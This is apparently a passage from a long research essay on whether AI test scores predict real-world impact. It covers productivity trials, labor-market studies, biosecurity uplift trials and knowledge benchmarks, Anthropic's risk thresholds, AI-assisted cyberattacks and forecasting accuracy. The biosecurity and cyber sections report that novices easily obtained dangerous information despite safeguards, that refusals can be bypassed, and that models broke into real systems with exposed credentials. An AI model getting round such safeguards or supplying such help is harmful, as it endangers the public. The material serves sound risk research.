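Even when a model does a task well, the person using it may not finish sooner, because writing instructions and checking the answer take time. METR, which tests AI agents, ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

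The result applies to people who know their own code very well, using the tools of early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

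METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

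A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The true average saving is 22%. If the developer submits only the first seven because doing the others without AI would be miserable, the measured saving is 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell by how much.

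People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the developers who had felt faster while working more slowly.

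METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This supports the ranking inference, because the newer and stronger model helped people more. The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with using no AI.

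### From more code to more software

Faster coding may not increase a company's output, because the delay may only move to another stage of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using records of code, projects and calendars. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. This method works if the firms would otherwise have developed similarly.

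Coding assistants, which suggest code as someone types, had small effects. Agents, which can complete longer tasks partly on their own, raised lines of code written by 30% and code submissions by 23%. But the firms did not finish significantly more pieces of work, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the code.

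Suppose a new feature takes four hours to write, three to review, and three to plan and test. If AI halves the writing time but adds an hour of review, the total falls from ten hours to nine. Doubling the coding speed therefore saves only 10% of the total time.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports a similar pattern in research by Mert Demirer and colleagues. They found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached the app stores without a matching rise in downloads or reviews, so some of the extra software may have had few users.

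Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% is compatible with the data.

### Danish records and American payrolls

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is the best-known study that found almost no effect on workers. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and legal professionals. The study compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. It found no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and its confidence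 intervals rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Workers in the study reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their work time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. A saving that small is unlikely to lead an employer to reorganize a department. The surveys ended before agents became common, so the study is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but weak evidence about current tools.

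*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare employment across age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI became widespread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline.

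Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their data to June 2026 in an August 2026 revision. They now estimate that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They say the gap has widened steadily, but they find no widespread job loss across the economy.

The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between exposed jobs and other jobs, not the share of exposed jobs that have disappeared. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group then has 90 workers and the other has 110, a gap of 18% (90 / 110 = 0.82), though everyone still has a job. The real gap probably reflects both this kind of movement and some people who can't find work.

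AI may not have caused all of it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for shocks to each firm, so that they would not mistake a bad year for a whole company for an effect of AI. Companies might still have responded to expensive credit by cutting junior programmers in particular, but the gap has kept growing years after rates rose, which makes that explanation less plausible.

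Anthropic's researchers looked for the same pattern in a government household survey. They found that young people were 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers. But someone who has never worked in an occupation may not be counted as unemployed in it, and people who aren't hired may stay in their old jobs or go back to school.

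People at 58 companies that use Claude also described reduced hiring, but few layoffs, in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). They often said that AI was most valuable when they reorganized jobs around it, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that the pace of AI's economic effects depends on institutions.

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in using AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, while junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Greater demand for Claude could also explain the rise in sales per person, but individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. Checking has become the limit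 at Anthropic too, because non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

The Danish and American findings can both be right, because firms can leave current employees' pay and hours unchanged while hiring fewer beginners, and the later American data cover much stronger AI systems. But the American findings provide little evidence about the professions whose exams made headlines. Most American lawyers are about 25 when they finish law school, and doctors finish their training even later, so the 22-to-25 age group includes hardly any lawyers or doctors.

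### Radiologists after a decade of good test scores

Software matched specialists on a test earlier in radiology than in law, so there has been more time to see what followed. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would do better within five years. The next year, a Stanford team reported that its program, CheXNet, was better than the average radiologist at detecting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays.

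Demand for radiologists grew anyway. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. Radiologists' average income reached $520,000 in 2025, which Mousa says was 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that time, so the real increase was closer to 9%.

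Part of the explanation is that reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to a study that Mousa cites. They also talk to other doctors, supervise scans and train junior staff. A program like CheXNet looks for certain findings on one kind of image, and it may do worse at a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in its training data. Regulators and insurers have also been reluctant to let software read scans on its own.

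Hospitals also order more scans when scanning gets faster and cheaper. If AI lets each radiologist read 20% more scans but the number of scans grows by 30%, the hospital needs about 8% more radiologists (1.3 / 1.2 ≈ 1.08). The number of scans can't outgrow productivity forever, and a system that could read every kind of scan without supervision would change the calculation. Still, radiology shows that a profession can grow for years after software beats its members on a narrow test.

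### What the national figures can show

In the US, the professions with the best-known exams grew slightly in the period just after GPT-4's exam results of March 2023. Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates show that jobs for lawyers rose from about 859,000 in 2023 to 865,000 in 2024. Jobs for physicians and surgeons rose from about 835,000 to 839,000, and those for accountants and auditors from about 1.56 million to 1.58 million.

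These totals can't isolate AI's effect, because nobody knows how many lawyers or accountants there would have been without it. An aging population needs more doctors, while the number of residency places limits how many can train. Fewer students have been choosing accounting, which can hold down employment even if firms want to hire. The totals could also hide a loss among beginners. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 5% of accountants, a 19% drop in their number would lower the total by less than 1%, and ordinary growth could offset that.

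AI's effect on the whole economy is also hard to see. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes AI's effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed so far. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the staff think this mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They expect the larger changes to come later.

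AI has also raised GDP through the money companies spend on building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the boom in data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that the US imports 75% of this, mostly computers, and imports don't add to GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in spending on domestic production (1.3 × 0.25), close to the model's final estimate of the effect on GDP.

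Rising AI share prices have also made people richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect doubles the estimate to 0.6% and puts unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Furman stresses that this is only one model. If both the building and the stock gains ended, the model predicts about half a percentage point less growth in the following year, but no recession.

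None of this measures how well AI does anyone's job. Furman left productivity gains from AI out of the model, so it would give the same 0.3% if the new data centers stood idle. He believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

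## Do knowledge tests show dangerous capability?

An employer who relies too heavily on an exam score discovers the mistake when the work comes back wrong. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the equivalent evidence would be an attack. Researchers hope never to observe one, so they have to judge the danger from tests that stop well short of it.

### From question sets to trials

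The simplest exams test factual knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of expert-prepared multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers often try to lower a model's score on this test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, presents a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. On two small models, the method lowered the biology and cybersecurity scores further than an earlier method did and preserved slightly more general knowledge.

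The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to a scientist's daily work. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, so a blind guess is right at most about once in 16 tries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score as 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need an image. That is well above chance on this test, though it would be below chance on a four-option exam.

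In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) (METR, 2026). That would be an outstanding pass on a credential exam, but the Beam report describes the VCT as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

An uplift trial measures how well people perform with and without AI, instead of testing the model itself. If 30% of participants with AI succeed, compared with 10% of those without it, the uplift is threefold.

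### Large gains on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, including the VCT. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

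The effect is large, but some of it may come from copying. The trial measured performance on a set of questions, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. A novice who pasted a question into a chatbot and submitted the reply would have shown a lot of uplift without learning any biology. The trial is more informative about access, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

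### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site in which participants had to do the work in a real laboratory, not just copy an answer. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, they worked for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

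The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

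The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

Other results leaned toward AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
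| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who kept up attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

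Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who predicted that the trial's success rates would be 27% with AI and 12% without. Both numbers were far too high, but their ratio, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore showed that the work is harder than respondents thought, but did not settle how much AI helps.

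### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. To check this, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examines a task with a planning stage that participants could do entirely on a computer.

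The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, although the original coding counted 56 as having the right plan. Twelve people succeeded at the hands-on stage, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The lower figure had made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The 29 may also have been the most careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with a good plan.

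The AI models often gave bad advice at the planning stage, on a problem that required no laboratory skill, even though the best of them outscored most virologists on the VCT's troubleshooting questions. Novices were also poorly equipped to notice the mistakes, much like the patients who couldn't tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They think a new trial might find more uplift, so the 2025 result is little reassurance about current systems. But novices would still have to carry out a better plan in the lab, and a reanalysis of old transcripts can't show how many would succeed.

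Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, whose lack of skill limits them, from organized groups that can pool skills and equipment. A state program may gain little in relative terms because it already has experts, but a small improvement there could matter more. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials that an amateur would first have to obtain.

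Other trials are smaller and have mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them in a table (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A 2024 exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and neither did an Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Of two laboratory pilots from 2025, with eight and ten people, one found no evidence of uplift and the other found a trend in favor of AI. A trial of Claude Opus 4 found a 2.53-fold uplift, compared with 1.70-fold for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

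*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing estimates of how much AI helps on paper with estimates of how much it helps in the laboratory, because the studies measure such different things. The estimates therefore don't justify concluding that AI helps a lot on paper and little in the laboratory. The date of the model also matters, since the trials on paper that found no uplift in 2024 used much weaker systems than the later ones that found some.

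### What a pass and a fail are worth

A knowledge test is better at ruling out danger than at proving it. Someone may know the theory and be unable to do the bench work, but it's hard to see how a model could guide anyone through that work without knowing the theory.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 10% give real uplift. The test is fairly easy for a modern model, so 95% of the dangerous models pass, and so do 60% of the rest.

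| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives real uplift | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

Of the 635 models that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 15%. Of the 365 that fail, 5 are dangerous, so a fail lowers it to about 1.4%. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), and a fail divides them by 8 (0.40 / 0.05).

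These percentages are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. As models improve, more harmless ones will pass. If 90% of them do, a pass raises the probability only from 10% to 10.5%. A developer whose new models all pass the VCT therefore learns almost nothing from another pass.

A failing score is reassuring only if the model answered as well as it could. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero on one of their benchmarks, so a low score could reflect a safeguard instead of a lack of knowledge. If 30% of the dangerous models failed because they refused to answer, a fail would lower the probability that a model is dangerous only to 7.7% (30 / 390), and a user who got around the refusals would still get the help. Training a model to do badly on WMDP creates a similar problem if the method suppresses answers to those questions without removing the underlying knowledge. Developers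 therefore need to test a version of the model without safeguards and use questions that nobody has trained it to fail.

### How Anthropic uses the tests

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models, lists the VCT as one of the evaluations for CB-1.

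The question sets are only part of the assessment. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had experts probe the model and ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario.

When a model does well enough on these tests, Anthropic doesn't wait for proof that the model would help a real attacker. It says it "treats" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. This amounts to a decision about safeguards, and someone could agree with it while thinking the model probably gives a novice little help in a laboratory.

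Anthropic has so far reached the opposite decision for CB-2. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the threshold, but the company is keeping safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had revised its definition of the threshold for novel weapons by August, so "not crossed" may not mean quite the same in September as it did in April.

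Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Missing such a jump would be a serious problem for a threshold meant to trigger precautions in time.

The assessments affect who can use which AI systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

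### Acting before there is proof

The best argument for acting when a model passes a knowledge test is that proof of dangerous capability comes too late. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by someone who helped run that trial, argues that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends that a new trial run about every six months and that AI companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also calls for pilot trials with experts, which will be harder to run.

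Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. If so, novices with better advice or more time might improve on the low success rates in Hong's trial. Even in that trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners.

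However, passing a knowledge test is weak evidence of dangerous capability, and safeguards can hinder people with no bad intentions. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocks were false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the model still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which a vaccine researcher could easily need help with.

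An inequality shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the probability that a model gives real uplift, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it does. Safeguards are worth having when pH > C, or equivalently when H > C/p.

| Situation | Probability of real uplift | Safeguards pay off if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| After a fail | 1.4% | 73 times C |
| Before the test | 10% | 10 times C |
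| After a pass | 15% | 6.7 times C |

H is the harm that the safeguards prevent, which is smaller than the harm of an attack. Someone who instead weighs a whole pandemic against some blocked chemistry homework will want safeguards in every row, and the test result will hardly matter to them. But if an attacker could get the same help from a freely downloadable model with no safeguards, blocking requests to Claude would prevent little harm, and even a pass on the test might not justify blocking harmless requests. So the disagreement is largely about what else an attacker could use, which biology exams don't measure.

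Narrow safeguards make C small. Blocking a few kinds of request while exempting verified laboratories disrupts legitimate work much less than refusing all biology requests, and a developer can loosen the blocks later, as Anthropic did. Passing a knowledge test seems to be enough evidence to justify measures like these, but much too little to justify banning a model or announcing that it can turn amateurs into bioterrorists.

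### Hacking contests and recorded attacks

In cybersecurity, researchers can compare test scores with real harm, because people attack computers every day. They can also compare AI with people in "capture the flag" contests, where teams break into prepared computer systems to find hidden pieces of text. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, opened two such contests to AI teams. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

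If contest scores indicate danger, attacks should have risen afterward, but for a while they apparently didn't. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in late September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case on November 3, when Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, covered the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

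Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to software, originally built for security testers, that lets AI agents run attacks largely by themselves. Attackers reportedly used one such tool in a breach at the European Commission. The rise had therefore begun while officials were still predicting it, so even recorded attacks are a delayed measure of harm.

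None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thinks AI tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, and cost little to run because attackers can use cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones.

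More than a year before the attacks of autumn 2026, the contests showed that AI could break into systems as well as many skilled people. They didn't show when attackers would start using it at scale. They also pointed to the wrong kind of attack, because contests reward solving the hardest puzzles, while the attackers gained from trying easy methods on a great many targets.

An AI agent can compromise more organizations than a more skilled human if it attacks enough of them. In a hypothetical example, a human expert who attacks 10 organizations and gets into 20% of them has 2 victims, while an agent that attacks 1,000 and gets into only 2% has 20. A 98% failure rate would disqualify the agent from legal work, where one invented case can ruin a brief, but an attacker can ignore the failures.

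A poor contest score is therefore less reassuring than a poor score on a virology test. In the earlier example, a fail was informative because 95% of dangerous models passed. If cheap, mediocre models are dangerous too, perhaps only 60% of dangerous models would pass a hard hacking test. If 60% of harmless models also passed, the probability that a model is dangerous would stay at 10% whether it passed or failed.

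In some security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These accidents resembled the autumn's attacks much more closely than a contest does.

On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The models' success may well be a warning of more inventive attacks, but organizations already had reason to fix their old weaknesses about three months earlier.

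## Do exam milestones mislead forecasts of AI?

A forecast needs an outcome that people can check later. "Human-level AI" is too vague for that, so forecasters often use human-referenced milestones, which are targets defined by human performance, such as passing an exam or matching an expert. Exams are easy to check because they come with scores and percentiles. But a forecast about an exam predicts only the exam result, and readers often take it as a prediction of something larger.

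### Exams inside forecasting questions

One of the best-known AI forecasts is on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In January 2020, a user called Anthony asked, "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" About 1,700 people have since answered.

Whether a system counts as "weakly general" depends on a list of tests, although the phrase suggests broad ability. The system must pass "a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", which was part of a competition where judges tried to tell chatbots from people. It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college admission test, working from images of the pages and with "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data". It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under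 100 hours of play.

In July 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for human-like AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The median has since moved later.

| When people made the forecast | Median date | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Around 2051 | About 31 years |
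| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | About 2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | About 2 years |

For three years, forecasts put the milestone about two years away, while AI systems went from passing the bar exam to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than SAT math. The milestone's detailed conditions probably explain much of this. A model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and a developer has little reason to remove them from the training data or to train the model on an old video game. The forecast date in 2028 is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be useful, and a laboratory could also meet every condition with a system that can't do anyone's job.

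Surveys of researchers use similar milestones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 for the organization AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One of their 39 tasks was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a university mathematics contest. Another was to write a high school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

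The survey also included two overall milestones. The first was the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second used almost the same words but referred to every occupation instead of every task. The researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although one would expect similar dates because jobs consist largely of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

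Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they had been told not to. The level inference goes from tasks to jobs in one step, so it leaves out a transition that AI researchers seem to think could take decades.

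The Forecasting Research Institute defines general AI by work instead of exams. A system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, 22 years after the Metaculus date. Most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions, though the two groups of forecasters also differ.

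### How well people predicted test scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each one. Two of the benchmarks resemble exams: MATH, a set of math contest problems with written answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the predictions with the scores as of June 30, 2022.

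On MATH, the forecasters predicted 12.7% and the best system got 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far above the range they had thought likely. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group with a strong track record, which gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

The MATH result came out on the day the contest closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic if the contest had ended a day earlier. A single year's score can make forecasters look much better or worse than they are. These forecasters also overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Models' capabilities were improving faster than people expected, while their reliability was improving somewhat more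 slowly than expected.

Some forecasters did better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the top MATH score reached 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. He and the Metaculus crowd did best. The paid forecasters' median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored far above the paid forecasters' whole range.

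The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
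| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Math Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But scores on different tests tend to rise together, so one period of fast progress could produce all four surprises. If the results always came together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of their four forecasts. The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and that single mistake may explain all four misses.

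The same participants expected other technology to progress faster than it did. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Progress in carbon capture also depends on funding and building industrial plants, which may make it more like changing a profession than like passing a test.

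The largest forecasting errors may be in research mathematics. In 2023 the researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. By mid-2026 AI had proved dozens of research theorems, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Kelly and colleagues also describe computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

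Recent forecasts of scores can also look worse than they were. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. But the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted, so 14% meant solving about two problems and 33% meant solving five.

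### Forecasts of revenue, jobs and public concern

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has summed up a common view that models get more impressive at the rate optimists expect, but more useful only at the slower rate skeptics expect. If so, people should tend to underestimate test scores and overestimate effects. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted both for the end of 2025, which allows a partial test of this view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

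| What people predicted | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Hacking contest tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
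| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

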